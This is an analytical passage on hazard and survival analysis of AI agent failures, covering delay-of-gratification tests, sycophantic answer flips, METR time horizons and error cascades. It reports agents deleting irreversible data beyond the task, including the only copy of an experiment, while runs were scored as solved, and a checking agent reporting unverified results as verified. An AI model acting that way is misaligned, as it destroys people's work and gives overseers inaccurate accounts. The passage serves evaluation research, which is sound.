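To compare models or test conditions, a tester can fit a logistic regression to the hazard. The data need one row for each step that each episode took. The outcome is 1 in the row where the episode failed and 0 in all the others. The model is

log(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + βx

where αₜ is a separate term for each step and x describes the condition, such as which model was running. The separate terms allow the hazard to rise, fall or jump around. If the regression contains nothing else, it reproduces the Kaplan–Meier hazards exactly.

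The quantity e^β is an *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 2 raises a hazard of 1% to about 2%, and a hazard of 10% to about 18%. An episode contributes no more rows once it finishes or reaches its limit, so the coefficients describe the risk among agents that are still working. To get cumulative incidence from the regression, the tester also has to model the chance of finishing.

With a single β, the odds ratio is the same at every step, which can hide changes in the agents' relative risk. Agent A is riskier than Agent B up to step 8 and much safer at steps 9 and 10, but a regression with one coefficient for the agent would give an odds ratio close to 1, as if the two were equally risky throughout. Adding an interaction between agent and step lets the difference between the agents vary with the step. This requires more data, because each step or group of steps has its own coefficient for that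 difference.

### A 20-step waiting task

The largest study of this kind, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), uses a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. It covers 84,540 runs from eight model families. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. Waiting to the end earned twice as much. The researchers varied the agent's assigned age, how strongly it craved sweets, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

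Each run either gave in, which counted as failure, or reached step 20, so there were no competing events and the Kaplan–Meier method fits well. The paper reports that 17.6% of runs gave in. (Its count of 14,025 is 16.6% of all runs, so the higher figure may be an average over conditions of unequal size.) About 6.2% of runs gave in at the first step. Given the reported total, the hazard must have averaged about 0.7% per step over the next 19 steps, roughly a ninth of its initial value. A one-step test would have caught about a third of the failures, and multiplying its result by 20 would have greatly overestimated the total.

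The models did not all follow this pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues describe three shapes:

- **Nearly flat:** GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low hazard throughout.
- **Early peak:** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly failed in the first few steps.
- **Two peaks:** Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small failed early, and then again towards the end, around steps 14 to 19.

A ten-step test would have missed the second peak. These groups are rough, though. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-235B, listing its hazard as nearly flat in one place and as having an early peak in another, and only 15 of the failures it classified came from GPT-4o mini, which is too few to show a shape. The evidence that the curves have different shapes comes from plotting each model's hazard separately. The paper's pooled regression can't represent those differences because it includes model family only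 as a constant shift.

The paper also reports a median time to failure of about 17 steps among the runs that failed. This can't be right, because its restricted mean survival time of 16.5 steps implies that those runs failed after fewer than five steps on average.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion paper, reports an even sharper early peak. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran the same task 19,200 times, failing at the first step in 12.5% of runs and at some point in 24.1%. Both papers report similar numbers of failures for this model, so they may share runs and should not count as independent evidence.

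The two regressions still differ on the effect of seeing other agents. For Gemini alone, an agent that couldn't see the others had 0.78 times the odds of giving in at each step. Across all eight families, the odds ratio was 0.99, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Requiring the agent to question itself raised the odds of giving in by 42% for Gemini and 10% overall. Manakina and colleagues clustered the standard errors by trial, which is sensible when agents in the same trial can influence one another.

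The assigned personalities had much larger effects. Across the eight families, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, which would raise a hazard of 1% to about 8%. When the researchers removed the ages and cravings, the early peak shrank and nearly all runs lasted to the end. Much of the peak may therefore come from agents acting out an impatient character. Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that pooling different kinds of run can also make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each kind.

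Taking a marshmallow is a stand-in for a safety failure. It harms nobody, the agent has only two possible actions, and the agent's earlier choices don't change its environment. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The study is good evidence that hazards can have different shapes under the same test, but it can't show which shape the hazard has for a current agent looking after a company's servers.

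### Conversations under pressure

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to a failure closer to ordinary use, in which a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user pushes back. Nine models answered questions from 39 academic subjects. After a correct first answer, the user sent up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagreed. The study counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations with no wrong answer after eight rounds as censored. The data cover 36,951 turns.

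The paper compares several ways of predicting when a model will give way. A *Cox model* multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the predictors:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Its factor for a given predictor is the same at every turn unless the analyst adds an interaction with time. An *accelerated-failure-time model* stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead:

log T = μ + σε

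Here μ depends on the predictors, σ sets the spread and ε is random noise. A predictor that raises μ by 0.69 doubles the typical time to failure. Fitting this kind of model requires assuming a shape for the noise, and the researchers tried three, including the Weibull.

Li and colleagues paid particular attention to *drift*, a measure of how much the user's messages change in meaning. They measured it by converting each message into a list of numbers and comparing it with the previous message's. *Cumulative drift* is the sum of these changes since the conversation began. A large change from one message to the next was associated with a higher risk of failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o in the Cox model. High cumulative drift was associated with a lower risk, an effect that Li and colleagues call "protective" and attribute to models adapting as the conversation continues.

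### Does cumulative drift protect a conversation?

Cumulative drift sums the differences between consecutive messages, so it grows with the number of turns. Suppose every message differs from the previous one by 0.5. If the sum stops at the failure, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a cumulative drift of 0.5, and one that fails at turn 7 has a cumulative drift of 3.0. High drift would then predict long survival perfectly, even if drift had no effect on the model. This is called a *leak* because the predictor contains the outcome.

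Whether this happened depends on the type of statistical model. The Cox model compares a conversation that fails at turn 5 with others that have also reached turn 5. They have all had the same number of messages, so length alone can't make cumulative drift look protective. Selection still can, because conversations that have survived large changes may involve questions the language model answers reliably, while those with less reliable answers have already failed. Past drift would then be associated with a lower risk of failure without having reduced it.

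The accelerated-failure-time models are more vulnerable to bias because they use one summary of drift for each whole conversation. The paper does not specify which turns the summary covers. If it covers only the turns up to the failure, it indirectly contains information about when the failure happened. Li and colleagues argue that the protective effect is not a statistical artefact, because it appears in both types of model, with typical survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long in the accelerated-failure-time version. But the effect could come from this leaked information in the accelerated-failure-time models and from selection in the other type.

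The design of the test makes a leak more plausible. Six of the eight challenges are fixed sentences, and the other two differ only in the wrong answer they suggest. The drift between messages therefore depends mostly on the order of the challenges, and the running total of drift indicates almost exactly how far the conversation has gone. The finding that sudden drift is harmful has a similar weakness, since some challenges may be more persuasive than others.

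The paper also reports results that are hard to reconcile with a protective effect. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, while the low-risk group lasted about 7.8 rounds or longer. Higher drift therefore went with earlier failure, unless the researchers formed these groups from predicted risk and mislabeled them.

The accuracy scores are also suspicious. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect. At round 8, one of the accelerated-failure-time models scored 0.000. Yet the paper's test of a warning system lists 140 held-out conversations, of which 52 never failed. To score zero on those 140, a model would have to predict almost exactly which would fail. A leak could produce that result, and so could a scoring method that left out the censored conversations. The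 Cox models scored about 0.45 at the same round, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always predicting 50%.

The paper's main measure of accuracy is a *concordance* of 0.874. In about 87% of comparable pairs of conversations, the one with the higher predicted risk failed first. Guessing would score 0.5. Some of that accuracy is probably real, because the predictors include which model was answering and how hard the question was. But the paper does not report a version without drift, so we can't tell how much of the score depends on drift. For now, 0.874 is best read as a likely overestimate of how well the method would predict failures during a live conversation.

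The warning system is a more practical test, provided that it used only the messages received so far. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and gave false alarms in 19% of those that didn't. For a simple threshold on drift, the rates were 62% and 32%. The sample of 140 conversations is puzzlingly small, since a fifth of the conversations behind 36,951 turns should be more than 800. Failures were also very common in the sample. If only 1% of real conversations failed and the alert rates stayed the same, about 4% of the conversations with an alert would go on to fail.

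A tester can prevent this kind of leak by choosing a turn in advance, such as turn 3, and keeping only conversations that are still correct at that point. The predictors then use data only up to turn 3, and the model predicts what happens from turn 4 onwards. Because every conversation has had the same number of turns by then, a running total no longer depends on how long the conversation lasted. If cumulative drift still predicted fewer failures, selection could still explain it. An experimenter could test that by randomly assigning some conversations a series of larger changes in wording and then giving every conversation the same challenges.

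## Why the risk can seem to fall as tasks get longer

Selection may also explain the hopeful claim that AI agents are less likely to fail the further they get into a task. The claim is based on data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives agents software tasks of different lengths and estimates each agent's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time.

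A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four engineers typically try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set, those measurements were missing or unreliable, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

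### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human time. Its success rate on tasks of length t would then be

S(t) = 2^(−t/L)

where L is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length of the chain squares the chance of success.

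The formula also predicts the task length for any other success rate. An agent should reach 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. In its original study, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are. Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has an extra parameter, but he did not test this formally.

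The results for people already fitted badly. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetical slip that makes the gap look smaller than it is.)

### The Weibull reanalysis

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k:

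S(t) = 2^(−(t/L)^k)

When k = 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard rises with t when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by about 24% each time t doubles. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind in February 2026 because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He gave little weight to the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had longer horizons but nearly the same k.

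The value of k matters most far from the 50% horizon. The table gives the predictions for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| Shape k | Task length for 99% success | Task length for 80% success | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 33 seconds | 17 minutes | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 9% |
| 0.37 | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 22% |

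A lower k improves the forecast for long tasks and worsens it for short ones. The last row fits the human results on long tasks well, but it implies that people are 99% reliable only on tasks that take less time than a blink. METR has no tasks that short, so the 99% figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/L)^b), where b sets the steepness. Ord reports that it fits slightly better than the Weibull, but that its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull and most versions of METR's curve did about equally well. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

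More runs of the same tasks would not settle this. In a separate note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while the whole set now has about 230. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

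Odd failures on easy tasks also affect the rest of the curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit failures on short tasks. Flattening a Weibull curve means lowering k, so a few broken tasks or formatting errors could make the hazard seem to fall with task length even if it did not fall within any run.

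### How a mixture produces a falling hazard

Suppose half of all runs have a 10% chance of failing at every step and the other half have a 1% chance. None of them ever becomes safer. If 1,000 runs start, the pooled results are:

| Steps completed | Runs left | Share of those with the 10% risk | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 771 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 627 | 28% | 3.5% |
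| 20 | 470 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 342 | 2% | 1.2% |

The pooled hazard falls because the risky runs tend to fail sooner and drop out of the pool. After 20 steps, a surviving run picked at random has a 2.2% risk of failing at the next step. But a supervisor who stops watching then because the agents seem reliable would be ignoring about 61 runs that still have a 10% risk at every step.

Engineers and demographers have known about this effect for decades. In 1963, the statistician Frank Proschan used it to explain why the pooled failure rate of air-conditioning systems on a fleet of Boeing 720 aircraft seemed to fall with time. The pooled rate could fall even if each system's rate was constant, as long as the rates differed between aircraft. James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin described similar effects in human populations in their 1985 paper "Heterogeneity's ruses", which Zhao cites as a classic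 statement of the problem. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. He also suggested that the slow decline in human success might come from pooling people of different ability.

Zhao shows that mixing can reproduce the agents' curves exactly. Any Weibull curve with k below 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves with different rates, and so is METR's curve if b is at most 1. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had a k of 0.53. One might therefore see Hamilton's estimates even if no agent became more reliable during a task. In Zhao's model, where task difficulty varies but does not depend on length, a fitted k of 0.6 implies only that k within each task is at least 0.6, so it could be 1 or even 2.

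### Task length is not time elapsed

The METR data do not measure hazards within runs. Each run contributes to the curve only whether the agent completed the task, not when it went wrong. The success rate at 60 minutes comes from one-hour tasks, and the rate at 120 minutes comes from different, two-hour tasks. To read the curve as the history of one run, we have to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*.

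Task length is also measured by how long the task takes a human. METR warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. Difficulty for an agent also doesn't rise smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an agent than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The more likely explanation is that METR's tasks in that range are about equally hard for agents. If the curve instead described single runs, agents would be almost immune to failure from minute 2 to minute 30 and then become vulnerable again.

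METR counts failures to complete a task, not unsafe actions, so even a proven fall in the hazard of task failure would not show that the hazard of unsafe actions falls as well. More capable agents fail fewer tasks and so reach later steps more often, where they may have more opportunities to do damage.

### What repeated runs reveal

METR typically runs each agent eight times on each task, which provides some of the missing information. Two runs of the same task share its difficulty. For both to succeed, they have to survive twice the cumulative hazard of one run, so a pair of runs should succeed together as often as a single run of a longer task whose cumulative hazard is double. In Zhao's model,

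P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard within tasks is constant, the chance that two 30-minute tasks both succeed should equal the chance that one 60-minute task succeeds. If the Weibull shape parameter k is 0.6, the hazard falls during a task, so the cumulative hazard takes longer to double and the matching single task is 95 minutes long. If k is 2, the hazard rises and the matching task is 42 minutes long.

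In November 2026, Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. No model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range for a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For GPT-5 in the newer release, k was about 2.2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.8, which points to a rising hazard. The results pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis of that release.

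But the evidence for a rise is fragile. When Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. Runs launched together may also agree because of a shared technical fault, which would make k look too high. Five leading models had enough data for an analysis using only pairs of runs launched at different times, and three of them still showed a rise. In the older release, all five leading models showed one.

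Zhao also describes an anonymous paper, under review at the time, that reached a similar conclusion by another method. It used the repeated runs to estimate how task difficulty varies, corrected for that variation and found shapes above 1. Both papers use METR's data, so they are not independent evidence about agents. METR's series ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so neither paper covers models released since then.

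### Longer tasks can be harder from the start

Both reanalyses depend on the prefix assumption, so Zhao tested it on an artificial task. A model had to calculate a chain of numbers, each from the one before, using two lists of coefficients in the prompt. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long version.

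The steps were the same, so the difference came from being part of a longer task. In a second experiment, the hazard over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b and most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

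If long tasks are harder from the first step, success drops faster with length, which looks like a rising hazard. The high values of k for leading models could therefore be as misleading as the low ones were. Zhao proves that as long as each task's chance of success falls with length, a single survival curve can always fit the results, so no analysis of final outcomes can detect the problem.

Step-by-step records avoid this difficulty. If a problem's average hazard never rises, the chance of getting all 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, the average chance of getting all 48 right was about 50 percentage points below that minimum, so the hazard must have been higher in the second half of the run for at least some problems. This is direct evidence that the hazard rose within runs, although the task was pure calculation,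 with no tools or environment.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also varied the length of tasks within the same family. Of three candidate curves, the one with a constant hazard fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. None of the three curves had a falling hazard, so the comparison can't show whether one would have fitted better. It does show that a constant hazard often describes the results better than a sudden collapse, at least over the lengths tested.

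### A study of 23,392 episodes

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion from Hamilton and Ord. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, three times each with two different harnesses. They argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. With the standard harness, average success was:

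| Human time for the task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Their prediction treats a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones, but it completed only 22%. In another of their examples, Mistral Nemo completed 12% of medium tasks when the prediction was 29%.

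Applying the same rule to all ten models weakens the case. The average predicted success rate on medium tasks is 62%, slightly above the observed 59.8%, but on long tasks it is 46%, below the observed 50.5%. Only two of the ten models did worse than predicted on long tasks, and one of them, GLM-4.5 Air, fell short by about two points. Even Mistral Nemo had a 12% success rate on long tasks, above its predicted 8%. Success rates were no lower on the longest tasks than on long ones, which is hard to reconcile with an accelerating decline.

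The multipliers are also rough, because a hazard per human minute means something different in each field. Khanal and colleagues note that some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for documents.

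The paper attributes the supposed acceleration to positive correlation between errors, because a confused agent stays confused. But at a fixed average error rate, correlation usually makes a flawless run more likely, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs, as in the Pólya urn example. If 2% of runs failed at every step and the rest never failed, the average error rate would be 2%, and 98% of runs would be flawless at any length. The bound in the paper's appendix, which has success falling faster as correlation rises, is therefore wrong. An early error can still do harm through a different mechanism, by raising the risk of later errors or making recovery impossible.

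One of the paper's own results suggests that longer tasks may simply be harder from the start, as they were in Zhao's experiment. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of episodes on short tasks and 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3 failed to do so in 2% and 11%. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign of correlated errors, but harder tasks would also explain it. Limits on steps and tokens may have added to the failures on long tasks too.

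### Data that would separate the explanations

To find out whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works, a tester should run each task many times and record the step at which each run first fails. If the pooled hazard falls only because easy and hard tasks are mixed, the hazard within each task will be flat. In the earlier example, a task with a 10% risk per step would still show about 10% at step 20. Only about 14 of every 100 runs would get that far, so the tester would need several hundred runs per task or a way to group tasks of similar difficulty.

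Differences between runs of the same task can produce the same illusion. An agent may choose a sound plan in half its runs and a poor one in the rest, and the runs with poor plans will fail first. To check for this, the tester can save the state of several surviving runs at step 20 and launch many continuations from each. If some states lead to far more failures than others, the runs already differed by then, and at least part of the fall in risk is probably due to selection.

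Testing the prefix assumption requires tasks of different lengths with the same opening, plus a record of whether each run is still correct at a fixed step. A small number of problems can be enough. When Zhao randomly assigned half of one experiment's 100 problems to each length, a simple comparison detected the effect in all 200 random splits. In another experiment, it detected the effect in 76% of splits.

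A safety evaluation also needs to record the step of the first unsafe action, separately from the step at which the task went wrong. Testers should estimate a separate hazard for the unsafe action, treating task completion as a competing event. They would then need to repeat the checks for mixing, because a task that is easy to complete may still give the model many chances to do harm.

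## Early errors that lead to later ones

An agent can make a mistake long before anyone could notice it, and the damage may come at another point in the run. A tester who wants to record when a failure happened has to choose between the time of the mistake, the time it first became noticeable, and the time of the damage.

### Three dates for one failure

Suppose an agent writes a false assumption into its plan at step 5, deletes the wrong files because of it at step 30, and reports an obviously wrong result at step 38. Step 5 is the *onset*, where the error enters. The harm happens at step 30, and step 38 is the *symptom*, where the error shows. Each date gives a different failure time and therefore a different hazard. Here is that run with three other invented ones, all 40 steps long:

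| Run | Onset | Harm | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 3 | 12 | none | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 36 |

If a test had stopped after step 20, three of the four runs would have counted as failures judged by onset, one judged by harm and none judged by symptom. The step at which harm occurs matters most for deciding whether to release the agent, while the onset is more useful to a developer who wants to fix the agent. A monitor could have stepped in during the gap between onset and harm, which was 25 steps in run 1 and zero in run 2.

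Run 2 resembles a case in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). An agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the agent's run as solved.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues identified when the error began (the onset) and when its symptom appeared in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the 88 question-answering runs, the median onset was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between onset and symptom was 67% of the run. They also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which errors typically began early and showed much later.

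Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Annotators placed the onset at the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom at the step where the agent gave its failing answer or the run ended. Many runs were also short. The median in the larger group was nine steps, so 18% of the way through is about the second step. In 55% of the runs from one system, the harness supplied the final answer after the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, so the timing of the symptom depended partly on that filter.

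In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven of them. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. However, the study sampled only failed runs, so it would probably have missed runs in which a response worked. Without successful runs for comparison, it also can't show how often early errors lead to failure, or whether they predict failure at all.

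A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and the paper reports no test of whether people applying the same rules would agree. It does compare Claude's onsets with older human labels for the "decisive" mistake in each run. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones, though the two labels mark slightly different things. The study also can't show when harm occurred, because in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

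Errors sometimes enter later. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built, the median first mistake in failed computer-use runs came at step 7, and the median run length was 24 steps. In failed software engineering runs, it came at step 14, more than halfway through the median length of 23. Annotators could not identify a first mistake in about 43% of the failed runs in the full data, so an analysis of when errors begin would count those runs as error-free.

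### How often one wrong step follows another

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 of computer use in a terminal, 565 of software engineering and 102 of biological data analysis. A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had and led away from any path to a solution. Human annotators located the first mistake in each run. The data also include a label for every step in the software and computer-use runs.

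In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore about 14 times as likely to be wrong after an error in software engineering, and 11 times as likely in computer use, though the earlier error may not have caused the later one.

Some of this may reflect how annotators divide a run into mistakes, since a single bad plan carried out over five commands can count as five wrong steps. The ratios also include runs with no wrong step, which make up 55% of the 2,416 software and computer-use runs. Those runs lower the error rate after a correct step and don't affect the rate after a wrong one. Based on typical run lengths in the benchmark, removing them would raise the rate after a correct step to roughly 8% in software and 13% in computer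 use, and would cut both ratios to about 4 or 5. This overcorrects, because it keeps only runs that contain an error, but it shows how much the ratios depend on which runs are included.

Language models then judged whether each mistake was fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Some decline is unavoidable, since the first mistake in a run can't be a consequence of an earlier one. The total number of mistakes also rose from one third to the next, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer fresh mistakes. For example, if the total had doubled from 100 in the first third to 200 in the last, the number of fresh mistakes would have risen from 58 to 78.

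Whether agents recovered from an early mistake depended heavily on the type of task. After a first mistake, they still solved about three quarters of the software tasks but fewer than one in five of the computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error that the agent has overlooked. In both types of task, agents that noticed their mistake were about as likely to recover as those that didn't.

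The paper also audited the runs for unsafe actions, and one judge model flagged 65. Most were overwritten files, deleted data or destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and cleared files to keep going. But the paper doesn't count how many came at each stage, or how many runs reached it, so we can't calculate a hazard. The total is also uncertain, because the two judge models disagreed more about safety than about anything else. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved contained an irreversible, destructive action.

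Of the 65 unsafe actions, 54% occurred at steps the annotations marked as correct. Deleting a directory can be a reasonable step towards finishing the task and still destroy somebody's work. A tester therefore can't tell when harm occurred by looking only at the steps labelled as errors.

### Judges that misdate failures

Humans can't read every long run, so testers increasingly ask a language model to find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues compared six such judges with the human labels on failed runs. The ranges below run from the worst judge to the best:

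| | Science | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of run | 12 steps | 28 steps | 35 steps |
| Found the exact step | 37–63% | 7–27% | 23–32% |
| Within three steps | 76–84% | 17–49% | 40–54% |
| Average error | 1.5–2.2 steps | 6.9–14.3 steps | 6.7–8.9 steps |

No judge found the first mistake in more than a third of the software or computer-use runs. The judges did much better on the short science runs, but those runs also cover a different subject and have fewer steps to choose from. The paper claims that accuracy also falls with length within each field, but the figure it cites for this is still a placeholder.

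Errors of this size in dating the onset of failures blur a hazard curve. If every failure began at step 20, a judge that is off by seven steps on average would spread its estimates over a dozen steps or more, making a brief spike in risk look like a smaller, longer rise.

Missed errors can distort hazard estimates more. Suppose 1,000 runs last 40 steps each, and errors enter 50 of them in steps 1 to 20 and another 50 in steps 21 to 40. The true hazard is nearly constant, at 5.0% in the first half and 5.3% in the second. If a judge finds 80% of the early errors but only 40% of the late ones, the measured hazards are 4.0% and 2.1%, so the agent seems to become safer as it works.

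When a judge model raises a false alarm, it records a failure that never happened. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 reported an error in about 55% of the correct software runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only about 17%, but it missed 68% of the runs that contained an error. The same data would therefore produce very different failure curves depending on which of the two models judged it.

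A tester who uses a judge should have people mark when errors occur in a random sample of runs at each length, including runs in which the judge found nothing. The sample shows whether the judge's accuracy changes with the position of the error. If it does, the tester can correct the rates or group steps into bands wide enough to cover the judge's timing mistakes. For harm, the system's own records are often better than a judge because they show when a file was deleted or a message was sent.

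### Does one error cause the next?

Even perfect labels would not show that errors cause errors. Suppose half of all runs go wrong at 1% of their steps and half at 30%, and every step is independent of the ones before it. In the pooled data, the chance of an error right after another error is

(0.01² + 0.30²) / (0.01 + 0.30) = 29%

and the chance after a correct step is

(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.99 + 0.70) = 13%

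An error is more than twice as likely after another error as after a correct step, even though no error affects later steps. An error only indicates that the run is one of the more error-prone ones, as in the second reading of the Pólya urn.

A more extreme mixture, in which 12% of runs went wrong at 40% of their steps and the rest never did, would reproduce the software rates of 40% and 3%. That mixture can't be right, because 46% of the software runs contained at least one wrong step, but a mixture with more groups might fit.

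One improvement is to compare steps only within the same run, which avoids comparing good runs with bad ones. In the example above, a very long run would have the same error rate after an error as after a correct step. In short runs, the comparison is biased toward showing a lower error rate after an error, as the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in their work on basketball shooting streaks. Suppose a 20-step run contains four errors in random order. If one step is an error, only three errors remain for the other 19 steps, so the next step is an error with probability 3/19, or 16%. After a correct step, all four errors remain, so the probability is 4/19, or 21%.

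The average gap is 1/(n − 1) for a run of n steps, which is 5 percentage points for 20 steps and 11 points for 10. Averaging the within-run differences therefore hides some real clustering. Comparing the data with random shuffles of each run fixes this, because the shuffles have the same bias.

A cluster of errors doesn't show that the early ones caused the later ones. A run may pass through a difficult stretch, such as a confusing set of files at steps 10 to 15, and errors would cluster there whether or not they influenced one another. To rule this out, an experimenter has to choose the steps at which errors occur.

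### Planting errors at random

To test whether an early error leads to later ones, an experimenter can save many runs at the same step and randomly choose which ones have a correct entry in the agent's history replaced with a wrong one. The replacement should leave the rest of the history, including its length, unchanged. Because hard and easy runs are equally likely to receive an error, a lasting difference between the two groups of runs can be attributed to the error.

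Suppose a model takes an unsafe action in the 20 steps after a planted error in 12 of 100 runs, compared with 5 of 100 runs over the same steps without the error. The difference is 7 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 15, so the error may have had no effect. The same rates in 400 runs per group would narrow the interval to between 3 and 11 points.

The experiment measures the effect of an error, but the tester must also account for how often such errors arise. If 30% of ordinary runs contain one by that step, the overall rate of unsafe actions is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 12% = 7.1%, of which 2.1 percentage points are due to the errors. This assumes that a planted error has the same effect as one the agent makes itself.

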